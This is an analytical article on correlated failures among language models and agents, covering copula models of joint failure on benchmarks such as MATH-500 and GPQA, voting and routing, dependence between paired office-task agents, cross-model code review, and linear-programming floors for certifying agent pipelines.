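Even with a correlation this weak, five models all fail on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04⁵ of questions, or 1.00001%. If they failed independently, the rate would be 0.0496⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, so the true rate is more than 30,000 times as high.

A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs in this example is much more accurate than assuming independence, but it still predicts that all five models fail together only about once in 740 questions. The true rate is once in 100. As the developer adds models, the common shock keeps the true all-wrong rate at or above 1%, while the rate predicted by the Gaussian copula falls towards zero. Chen proves that the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate grows without limit.

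### The tetrachoric correlation

Fitting a Gaussian copula to pass-or-fail results requires the correlation between the models' hidden scores. Karl Pearson worked out how to estimate it in 1900, using what is called the tetrachoric correlation. Each model is assumed to have a normally distributed score and to fail when that score is below a threshold, which is set to match the model's failure rate. The tetrachoric correlation is the value of ρ at which two models' scores are both below their thresholds as often as the models actually fail together. Turkmen and colleagues used this method for their twelve models.

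The tetrachoric correlation is easy to confuse with φ, the correlation between the failures themselves. In the common-shock example, φ is 0.19 but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.48. An analyst who put 0.19 into the copula would predict that two models fail together on 0.51% of questions, when the rate in the data is 1.16%. The error would be worse for larger groups of models.

Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and reports its effect. The models' failures had an average φ of 0.53, and with that number in the copula, the observed all-wrong rate was 32 times the predicted rate. With the tetrachoric correlation, which averaged 0.78, it was 2.5 times the predicted rate.

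### The 67 models

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, from small free ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, an all-wrong rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

| Fitted model | Predicted all-wrong rate | Observed rate divided by prediction |
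|---|---|---|
| One-factor Gaussian copula, using φ by mistake | 0.16% | 32 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 2.0 |

The one-factor copula gives every pair of models the same correlation, so Chen checked whether that simplification caused the gap. Chen estimated a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, but no set of 67 normal scores could have all of those correlations at once. Chen therefore used the nearest possible set of correlations, which lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74 and probably made the gap look slightly larger than it is. Even so, the prediction hardly changed.

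The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence does not by itself explain why its prediction was too low, because the fitted Clayton copula has a tail dependence of 0.69 and also predicted only half the observed rate. Each copula is fitted only to data on individual language models and pairs, and its formula then determines the joint probabilities for larger groups.

Chen also drew random groups of different sizes from the pool. The prediction was correct for groups of two because the copula had been fitted to pairs, but the gap between prediction and result widened steadily as the groups grew. Turkmen and colleagues may have found a good fit because they had only 12 models and compared the whole distribution of failures, in which the questions that every model misses are a small part. Their questions also had only two possible answers, so a model could be right half the time by guessing.

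Chen attributes the excess to a common shock, meaning that on some problems every model in the pool fails at once. This fits the numbers, but hard problems can have the same effect without any shared event. If each model independently has a 99% chance of failing a problem, all 67 will fail it about half the time. Some of the 17 problems may have been too hard for the models of mid-2026, and adding one stronger model could lower the rate.

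### Code, and questions without options

Chen repeated the measurement on harder mathematics, on programming contest problems, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6%) |
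| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0%) |

On MATH-Hard, the all-wrong rate was 8.3 times what the one-factor copula predicted. Chen warns against reading this as a stronger tendency to fail together, because the all-wrong rate was lower than on MATH-500. The fitted correlation was also lower, which made the prediction smaller. With the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would have been 3.3.

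For the programming problems, Chen ran each program against the contest's stress tests. The failure rate was 3.1 times the one-factor prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.2. Using φ by mistake would have raised the ratio to 17. A copula with a separate correlation for each pair reduced it to 1.7. Because that ratio is smaller and is based on only five failures, the evidence for a common shock in code is weak.

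The science questions show how much a test's format can matter. When they were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models compared with the reference answers. On 10 of the 79 questions, all 18 models were wrong. Among the models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

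Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 52 models know nothing about a question and each picks one of four options at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁵², about one in 3 million. A multiple-choice test can therefore record almost no joint failures on a subject that no model understands. Most work developers give agents, such as replying to a customer, has no list of options to guess from.

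The comparison is imperfect, partly because the free-response pool was smaller, and the models in a smaller pool are more likely to all be wrong on a question. On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, 15 models were all wrong on 6 of 200 questions, while every model in the larger pool was wrong on only 1 of 124. Removing the options may also make a question ambiguous if they showed what form the answer should take. The all-wrong rate also depends on the panel's strictness, and it is 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and 24.1% if all the judges must approve. The rate stays above zero either way, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

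### Few failures and faulty answer keys

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the MATH-500 result. At the predicted rate of 2.1%, we would expect about 7 of the 330 problems to be missed by every model, and 17 or more would occur only about once in a thousand such tests. The size of the gap is much less certain. Chen's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4, and it is calculated as if the 330 problems were a random sample, although they are the ones for which every model had a recorded answer.

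The study is also a preprint by one author. Besides the mistake with the correlation, Chen found that an early version of the grading program had misread long answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 points. Chen corrected both errors and released the graded results and the code, so checking the rest would take little work.

A faulty answer key is a more serious problem because its effect looks exactly like a common shock. If the key is wrong, all the models that solve the problem correctly are marked wrong together. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the key gives 9 instead of 6.

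Labelling errors are rare among all questions but can be common among those that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that labelling errors are more concentrated among the images that models fail than in the full set. Selecting only the problems that all 67 models miss is an extreme version of this kind of selection.

A small number of wrong reference answers would remove the gap on MATH-500. If 10 of the 17 problems had wrong reference answers, dropping them would leave 7 failures in 320 problems, or 2.2%, almost exactly the one-factor prediction. The number needed is probably somewhat higher, because dropping those problems would also reduce the joint failures of every pair and so lower the prediction. Working through the 17 problems by hand would settle the question.

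The programming result is better protected against faulty tests, because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which a Python solution accepted by the contest also passed the tests. The five joint failures therefore can't be due to impossible tests, though the time limit might still have rejected some correct but slow programs.

All 15 models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* failed on the same 5 of 305 multiple-choice legal questions, and the researchers looked for the cause of each failure. One question was about a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. At least three of the five failures were therefore due as much to the question as to the models, even though the questions had passed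 a review by legal experts.

If the answer key is wrong, the system may be working properly, and the developer should correct the test instead of replacing a model.

### What votes and routers recover

When the all-wrong rate is low, at least one model nearly always gives the correct answer, but the system still has to identify it. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted those that were right.

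Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right on 72.0% and the best judge on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little.

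All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of these, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and for these "wrong" sometimes means only that the judges sided with a minority. But human disagreement explained less than a seventh of the panel's shortfall. More than half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", which suggests that the models share a bias.

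The effective number of votes, like any figure based on pairs, cannot determine how often a majority fails. It also depends on whether the researcher correlates the models' answers or their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but it uses the correlation between their answers. Five perfect models would count as a single vote by this method, because they would always give the same answer.

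Voting also helps less than expected when the models differ in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On the harder set of questions, a group's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one.

Voting worked better when the models were about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. Failures had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the single model. The different models' vote was also more accurate, by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. These results give some support for mixing models, provided none is much weaker than the others.

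A vote is also more likely to return the right answer when a question has many possible wrong ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if wrong answers scatter, the right one can be the most common even when most models miss it. If the right answer is 12, and four models out of ten give it while the other six give six different numbers, the vote returns 12. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, so wrong answers can't scatter much, especially when most of the models that fail choose the same one.

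Routers have not done much better, although the evidence is narrower. On an easier mixture of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have raised that to 96.7%. Chen trained a simple router that gained half a percentage point on held-out questions, which could easily be chance. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model. Chen also asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question from a description of each model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

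On MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of problems, and all the models in the pool were wrong on the same 5.2%. A perfect router could therefore have corrected about two thirds of the best model's mistakes, so the results don't quite support Chen's description of mathematics as a field in which the all-wrong rate leaves little to gain. Nobody has tested how many mistakes a real router would correct, because Chen trained none on those problems.

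## Agents that share a model

In Chen's tests, failures were less correlated between different models than between repeated answers from one model. Each model answered the questions alone, but agents often pass work to one another. In August 2026, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj published an experiment on pairs of agents that did this. They changed the second agent's model and counted how often both agents failed.

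### The design

The agents did six kinds of short office task. For a shop, they worked out order totals, applied a refund policy and enforced limits on promotions. For a financial firm, they checked transactions against a limit, screened them against a watchlist and included a mandatory disclaimer. Each agent had a contract, which listed rules for its output. A program, not a language model, checked whether the output broke any of the strict rules.

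In the main design, one agent passed its output to a second, and the task succeeded only if both met their contracts. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a mid-sized model. The second ran the same model, or Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. The three pairings each did 6,000 tasks, for a total of 18,000.

Before they had any results, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

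- Two agents running the same model fail together more often than chance.
- Dependence falls, or at least does not rise, from the same model to another model by the same vendor, and from there to another vendor's model.
- Both agents succeed together more often than the product of their success rates.

They chose to measure dependence with Kendall's τₐ, which for pass-or-fail results is twice the covariance between the failures.

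### Two copies of one model

When both agents ran Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Independent agents with these failure rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, but these two both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90%).

The handoff is a series system, which succeeds only if both agents do, and in this design dependence between the agents raised the success rate. Both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with 38.1% if they had been independent. The first and third hypotheses therefore held. The registration described the third as showing that the independence calculation is too optimistic, but, as the paper explains, it shows that the calculation is too pessimistic for a series system.

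Judging by the same counts, the second agent would be a poor backup. If only one of the two agents had needed to succeed, the pair would have failed on 36.3% of tasks, hardly better than the 37.2% the second agent failed on its own.

### What a different model bought

The table is worked out from the published counts.

| Second agent | Mistral Small (same model) | Ministral 8B (same vendor) | Gemma 3 12B (another vendor) |
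|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Second agent succeeds when the first fails | 8.0% | 2.8% | 12.7% |

Switching to another vendor's model reduced joint failures from 36.3% to 33.1%. The excess over the rate expected if failures were independent fell from 21.6 to 19.1 percentage points, so nearly nine tenths of it remained. Ministral would have been a worse backup than a second copy of Mistral Small, because it failed on about half of all tasks, including nearly all those Mistral Small failed.

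The second hypothesis failed because τₐ was lower for the same vendor (0.364) than for another vendor (0.383). It was highest for the same model, at 0.433. The registration had set a weaker test for the whole idea, that τₐ should be lower for another vendor's model than for the same model. That test passed, with a difference of 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.06.

### Overlap, odds ratio and Yule's Q

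Taken at face value, the failed hypothesis suggests that agents from two companies share more weaknesses than two models from one company. A closer look at the measures gives a duller explanation. Let a be the number of tasks on which both agents fail, b the number on which only the first fails, c the number on which only the second fails, and d the number on which neither does. Then

overlap = a / (a + b + c),

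odds ratio = ad / (bc),

Yule's Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1).

Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of tasks that both agents fail divided by the number that at least one fails. Someone relying on a backup agent would notice it, but the agents' failure rates limit how high it can be. In the Ministral pairing, the first agent failed on 2,355 tasks and Ministral on 3,046. Even if Ministral had failed on every task that its partner did, the overlap would have been 2,355/3,046, or 77%, which is below the Gemma pairing's 79%. The correlation φ is also limited by failure rates. It could not exceed 0.79 in the Ministral pairing, while the Gemma pairing reached 0.82.

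| Second agent | Overlap | φ | Odds ratio | Yule's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 90% | 0.92 | 784 | 0.998 |
| Ministral 8B | 74% | 0.75 | 131 | 0.985 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 0.82 | 107 | 0.981 |

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first agent failed with its odds of failing when the first agent succeeded. When the first agent failed, Ministral failed 2,289 times and succeeded 66 times, or odds of about 35 to 1. When the first agent succeeded, Ministral failed 757 times and succeeded 2,888 times, or about 0.26 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 132. The table shows 131 because the researchers add half to each count so that a zero cannot make the ratio infinite. A higher failure rate doesn't change the odds ratio if it comes from counting each of Ministral's failures twice, because both odds double. Yule's Q expresses the same information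 on a scale from −1 to 1, but here all three values are so close to 1 that the differences are hard to see.

The odds ratios for Ministral and Gemma are in the order the researchers had predicted, but the difference between 131 and 107 could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that using a different model reduces dependence, and that also changing the vendor makes no reliable further difference. They tested only one model of each kind, so this is weak evidence about vendors in general. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the reversal, and they report all the measures for every pairing.

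The odds ratio still depends partly on ability. Suppose the second copy of Mistral Small had also failed at random on a fifth of the tasks it got right. It would still share all the same weaknesses with its partner, but the odds ratio would have dropped from 784 to about 55, well below Ministral's. Ministral's lower odds ratio may therefore mean that it has different weaknesses, or only that it makes more mistakes of its own. The comparison with Gemma is more reliable because Gemma failed almost exactly as often as the copy of Mistral Small it replaced.

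### Hard tasks or inherited mistakes

Failures also coincided in two smaller designs in which the agents never saw each other's work, so propagation is not the whole explanation. In one, two agents did the task side by side and at least one had to succeed. In the other, three agents did it and at least two had to succeed. The weakest association in any pairing was an odds ratio of about 18.5, for models from two vendors working side by side.

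The design with three agents also included a control, since two agents ran Mistral Small throughout and only the third changed its model. If the provider's servers or the mix of tasks had caused the differences between conditions, the unchanged pair should have been affected too. The pair's overlap stayed between 83% and 85%, and none of 15 comparisons found a significant difference. The control would not reveal a problem that affected only the third agent.

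The most likely reason for joint failures between unconnected agents is that some tasks were hard for all of these models, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of program versions. If every model failed two of the six kinds of task and none failed the other four, any two agents would fail together on a third of tasks, which is about the rate for Gemma and Mistral Small. Failure rates for each kind of task would show how close this is to the actual pattern. The researchers also limited every answer to 160 tokens (roughly 120 words) and cut off long prompts, whichever model an agent ran, so any model would fail a task that needed more room.

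The passing of errors from the first agent to the second still seems to matter a great deal. In an additional test, the first agent ran Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from xAI, and the second ran Mistral Small. The second agent failed on 5.9% of tasks, compared with 37.2% when both agents ran Mistral Small. The tasks came from the same generators, so the difference must come largely from what the second agent received. Gemma probably repeated many of Mistral Small's mistakes for the same reason, and no choice of second model can prevent that if the model uses its input without checking it.

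Using a different model helped more when the agents worked separately than in the handoff. In the three-agent design, running the changed agent on Gemma reduced its overlap with an unchanged agent from 83% to 64%. If each agent failed on 39% of tasks, about three quarters of the excess joint failures would remain, compared with nearly nine tenths in the handoff. The three-agent result is the better guide for planning a backup or a vote, although the researchers registered only the handoff as their main test and treat the other designs as exploratory.

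### How far the result reaches

The experiment's main weakness is that its agents performed poorly. Few companies would use an agent that breaks its rules on 39% of tasks, and the researchers say the strength of the dependence in leading models is untested. The Grok test is closer to ordinary use. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and Mistral Small failed on all 33 of those, compared with about two joint failures expected by chance. Mistral Small also failed on another 80 tasks, so both models failed on only 29% of the tasks that at least one failed. The odds ratio was almost 1,500, the highest in the study, but it depends on the 0.5 added to the zero count of tasks that only Grok failed. Adding 1 instead would reduce the ratio to about 750.

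A test with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 as the first agent is much less useful. Of 2,000 planned tasks, 1,365 produced no usable result, nearly all because the model returned an empty answer. It might well have failed those tasks if it had answered. The remaining 635 tasks include only one joint failure.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. They publish AgentAssert, the software that checks the contracts, and they use the dependence to argue for a new certificate that the software can issue. They wrote the contracts and the scoring program too, and a scoring mistake could make correct agents appear to fail together. On the other hand, they released the code, and the experiment tests an assumption behind the lead author's earlier work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), which introduced AgentAssert, gave conditions under which guarantees for single agents combine into one for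 a whole chain, and the probabilistic version of that result requires independence.

### Dependence in other workflows

Designers of agent systems often assume that the agents' results are independent. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, examine systems that split a job into subtasks and treat each result as reliable and independent of the others, given the results it builds on. They report that this assumption often fails when the agents run. Their method runs the subtasks in order and accepts each short piece of text only if several different models support it. This raised accuracy by up to 30%, but it can't catch a mistake that all those models share.

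*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides the work of a team of agents into four stages and finds that 67% of failed runs went wrong at two or more of them. The overlap between stages ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. These figures need the same caution as the overlaps above, because each stage went wrong in about 55% of failed runs on average, and two independent stages with that rate would have an overlap of 0.38. The highest overlap is well above this, but the lowest ones may show little dependence within the failed runs.

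Much simpler programs can show similar dependence. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined two older kinds of program to judge the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. One takes a vote among 500 decision trees, and the other looks up the five most similar past cases. The programs were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. The published rates imply an odds ratio of about 27, not far from the 18.5 for unconnected agents from two vendors. The two programs work in quite different ways, but they learned from the same data and use the same 30 features of each record.

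This matters for systems that ask a person to step in when the components disagree, which Tunctürk and colleagues suggest as one way to protect a vote. The person never sees the errors on which the components agree. McDonnell and colleagues report that the two programs agreed in 90.6% of the cases where their system dangerously underestimated severity. The percentage is so high partly because the system takes the more severe verdict whenever the programs disagree, which removes most of the other underestimates. The published figures imply that without this rule, the programs would have agreed in about 41% of underestimates, which is still a large share.

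When the researchers enlarged the set of decision trees, it became slightly more accurate, but the programs disagreed less often and underestimates rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. They take this as a sign that better components can make disagreement a less reliable warning. But the larger set also used fewer features, so its improved accuracy may not be the only cause.

### Reviewers from another model

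Few studies have measured whether a reviewer misses the writer's own mistakes, which is the question for the refund agents. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes close. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The errors found in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both reviews and by 37 to 46% when different models did them.

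GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. Review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than same-model review. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed.

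A reviewer that can rewrite the work may also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) paired Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Claude's programs were significantly worse after Codex reviewed them than with no review. Codex fixed almost as many of the failures in its own programs as Claude did, so sharing a model did not make review useless. A reviewer that can rewrite programs is only partly a backup, because it can also fail and break a correct program.

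Stronger models do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and four versions of Claude, each judged 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Every model's rejection rate for wrong programs was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rate for correct ones. The reviewers had limited information and might do better with more. But a reviewer that accepts 77% of wrong programs would let 77% of the writer's mistakes through even if its errors were independent of the writer's.

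## Certifying a pipeline of agents without a dependence model

A developer who sells a chain of agents may have to guarantee that it completes a minimum share of its tasks. Multiplying the agents' success rates doesn't give a sound guarantee, because their failures coincide. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds hold for any dependence between the agents, but for three or more agents that each succeed on about 60% of tasks, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certified floor, a lower confidence bound on the chain's success rate that they calculate from how often groups of agents succeeded together, without a model of the dependence.

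### Why a fitted copula makes a poor guarantee

The developer could instead fit a Gaussian copula to the pairs of agents and report a lower confidence bound on the success rate it predicts. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.52%. The Gaussian copula that matches these rates implies that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks. Other joint distributions that match the same rates allow the chain's success rate to be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. This range is the identified set, meaning all the values consistent with the measurements.

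| Share of tasks | Lowest success rate for a chain | Gaussian copula | Highest success rate for a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 33.0% | 39.2% | 46.5% |
| Exactly two succeed | 40.4% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0% | 18.5% | 40.4% |
| None succeeds | 26.5% | 20.4% | 13.0% |

The Gaussian estimate for the chain could therefore be 6.2 percentage points too high or 7.3 points too low. Which distribution is worst depends on the system. The worst distribution for a chain is also the worst for a redundant system that needs one working agent, because all three agents fail on 26.5% of tasks. But it is the best for a two-out-of-three vote, because at least two agents succeed on the other 73.5%.

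Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a developer relying on the copula when the true distribution is the one in the left-hand column. For each number of tasks, they generated artificial results for the three agents 200 times, each time fitting the copula and calculating a 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate it predicts. The bound's coverage is how often it is at or below the true rate, and a sound 95% bound has coverage of at least 95%.

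| Tasks | Coverage when the copula is wrong | Coverage when the copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

More data makes the guarantee worse because a confidence bound allows only for sampling error. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves that allowance, but the copula's prediction stays 6.2 points above the true rate. The allowance is sometimes large enough to cover this gap with 250 tasks, but almost never with 2,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted model overstates the true rate, coverage falls to zero as the number of tasks grows.

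The simulation shows how bad the problem can be, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose the distribution for which the copula most overstates the chain's success rate. An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse in coverage with data drawn from a Gaussian copula. The researchers now acknowledge that this design couldn't have produced the effect, because the fitted model is correct for such data. A developer who ran all three agents on the same 2,000 tasks would easily notice the error, since all three would succeed on about 661 tasks, while the copula predicts 784.

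### Finding the worst case that fits the measurements

In the 19th century, George Boole asked how large or small the probability of a combination of events can be when only some of their probabilities are known. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) describes how Theodore Hailperin turned this into a linear program. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, given limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns.

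The unknowns are the shares of tasks that show each pattern of success and failure. With three agents, there are eight patterns. We write x₁₁₀ for the share of tasks on which agents 1 and 2 succeed and agent 3 fails, and name the other seven shares the same way. No share can be negative, and the eight shares add up to 1.

Each measured rate adds an equation. If agent 1 succeeds on a share p of tasks, then

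x₁₀₀ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₁ = p.

If agents 1 and 2 succeed together on a share q, then

x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = q.

The other agents and pairs have similar equations. The program then finds the smallest x₁₁₁, the share on which all three agents succeed, that satisfies every equation.

With three agents that have equal success rates and equal pair rates, we can solve the program by hand. The pair equations give x₁₁₀ = q − x₁₁₁ and x₁₀₁ = q − x₁₁₁. Substituting both into the equation for agent 1 gives

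x₁₀₀ = p − 2q + x₁₁₁.

Since x₁₀₀ cannot be negative, x₁₁₁ must be at least 2q − p. For the agents in the example, this lower bound is 2 × 0.4652 − 0.6 = 0.330, the 33.0% in the table. The worst case occurs when no agent ever succeeds alone. If 2q − p is negative, the lower bound is zero.

The formula is more useful for reliable agents. If three refund agents each succeed on 99% of cases and φ is 0.3 for every pair, both agents in any pair succeed on about 98.31% of cases. A chain of all three then succeeds on at least 97.6% of cases, whatever the dependence among all three. The Fréchet-Hoeffding minimum is 97% and the independence product is 97.03%, so the chain must succeed more often than it would if the agents were independent.

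When the rates differ, the floor becomes q₁₂ + q₁₃ − p₁, where qᵢⱼ is the joint success rate of agents i and j, and p₁ is the success rate of agent 1. The developer can number the agents to get the highest floor. This is one of the Hunter-Worsley bounds, which *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020) relates to linear programs of this kind.

The full linear program gives the best possible floor for the information supplied, because some joint distribution matches all the measurements and has exactly that success rate. It becomes impractical for large systems because the number of patterns grows from 16 for four agents to more than a quadrillion for fifty. Chang and Mori (2014), in *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, describe this growth as the method's main drawback and use a relaxed version of the program. Boros and Lee merge patterns into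 groups, which makes the program smaller but the bounds looser. In their tests with 18 events, an improved upper bound on the chance of at least one event was still 13.7% too high on average. If the events were failures in a chain of 18 agents, such an overestimate would lower the floor on the chain's success rate.

### Allowing for sampling error

A test only estimates an agent's true success rate, so Bhardwaj and colleagues put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each measured rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on s of n tasks. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which s or more successes would occur with some small probability, such as 5%. The upper end is the rate at which s or fewer would occur with that probability. For an agent that succeeds on all of 100 tasks, the lower end is the rate r for which r¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, or 97.0%. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so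 it is valid even for small samples.

The certificate fails if any interval misses its true rate, so the researchers use a Bonferroni correction to divide the permitted error among the intervals. Ten rates have ten intervals with two ends each, so a total error of 5% leaves 0.25% for each end. The chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is then at most 5%, however the errors are related.

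The linear program uses these intervals in place of exact equations and again finds the smallest joint success rate, which is the certified floor. If every interval contains its true rate, the true joint distribution satisfies the program's constraints, so the floor cannot be higher than the true success rate. This holds however the agents' failures are related, but it requires the tasks to be independent draws from the same mix.

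Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four agents that all ran Mistral Small. The agents had worked separately on 717 tasks in a test of three-out-of-four voting, so they did not form an actual chain. All four succeeded on 53.28% of the tasks.

| Rates used | Identified set, if the measured rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
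| Single agents, pairs and groups of three (14 rates) | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

The groups of three raise the certified floor by 16.6 percentage points, but they raise the bottom of the identified set by only about two. Most of the improvement comes from a smaller loss to sampling error. A formula for four agents shows why the loss is so large with pairs:

P(all four succeed) ≥ q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₁₄ − 2p₁.

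Each interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured rate. If the three pair rates are all 5 points too high and p₁ is 5 points too low, the errors add up to 25 points, close to the actual drop of 26 points, from 50.8% to 24.55%. With a hundred times as many tasks, the intervals would be about a tenth as wide, and most of the advantage of measuring groups of three would disappear.

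Adding more rates can lower the floor, because each new rate uses part of the 5% and widens all the other intervals. To prevent this, a developer can divide the 5% among all 14 rates from the start, even if the program uses only ten of them. In the four-agent test, this would have reduced the floor based on pairs from 24.55% to 23.57%.

The researchers also tested whether the agents' results were independent from one task to the next. The dependence they found would increase the variance of a measured rate by at most 15%. Even a 50% increase would lower the four-agent floor only from 41.2% to 38.5%.

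A fitted copula is much less worrying for these four agents than in the simulation. Any model that reproduced their measured success rates and pair rates would put the joint success rate between 50.8% and 55.7%, so its estimate could exceed the observed 53.3% by at most about 2.4 points.

### When a direct count is better

All four agents had done the same 717 tasks, so the researchers could count the 382 tasks on which all four succeeded. A 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on this joint success rate is about 50%, almost nine percentage points above the floor from the linear program. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct bound whenever a developer has scored every agent on the same tasks in the complete system.

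Their software uses the linear program unless the user confirms that this has happened. Forgetting to confirm it gives a lower floor than necessary, but confirming it wrongly makes the certificate invalid. The default is also unsafe for some data, because a pair rate is meaningful only if both agents did the same tasks. If the table of results combines separate tests and puts unrelated tasks in the same row, the pair rates and the floor are wrong.

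The linear program is useful when a developer has tested some groups of agents together but never all of them at once. For example, a company might have used a search agent with a writer in one product, the writer with a reviewer in another, and the search agent with the reviewer in a third. It could then estimate a floor on the reliability of a chain of all three before building it. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (2003) shows that the method also works when some rates are missing or when the engineer knows only a limit on them.

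This works only if the three products had the same mix of tasks as the planned chain. Otherwise, the pair rates may be inconsistent, in which case no joint distribution fits them and the program has no solution. According to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020), checking whether a set of pair rates is possible is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set, but the check is easy with three or four agents.

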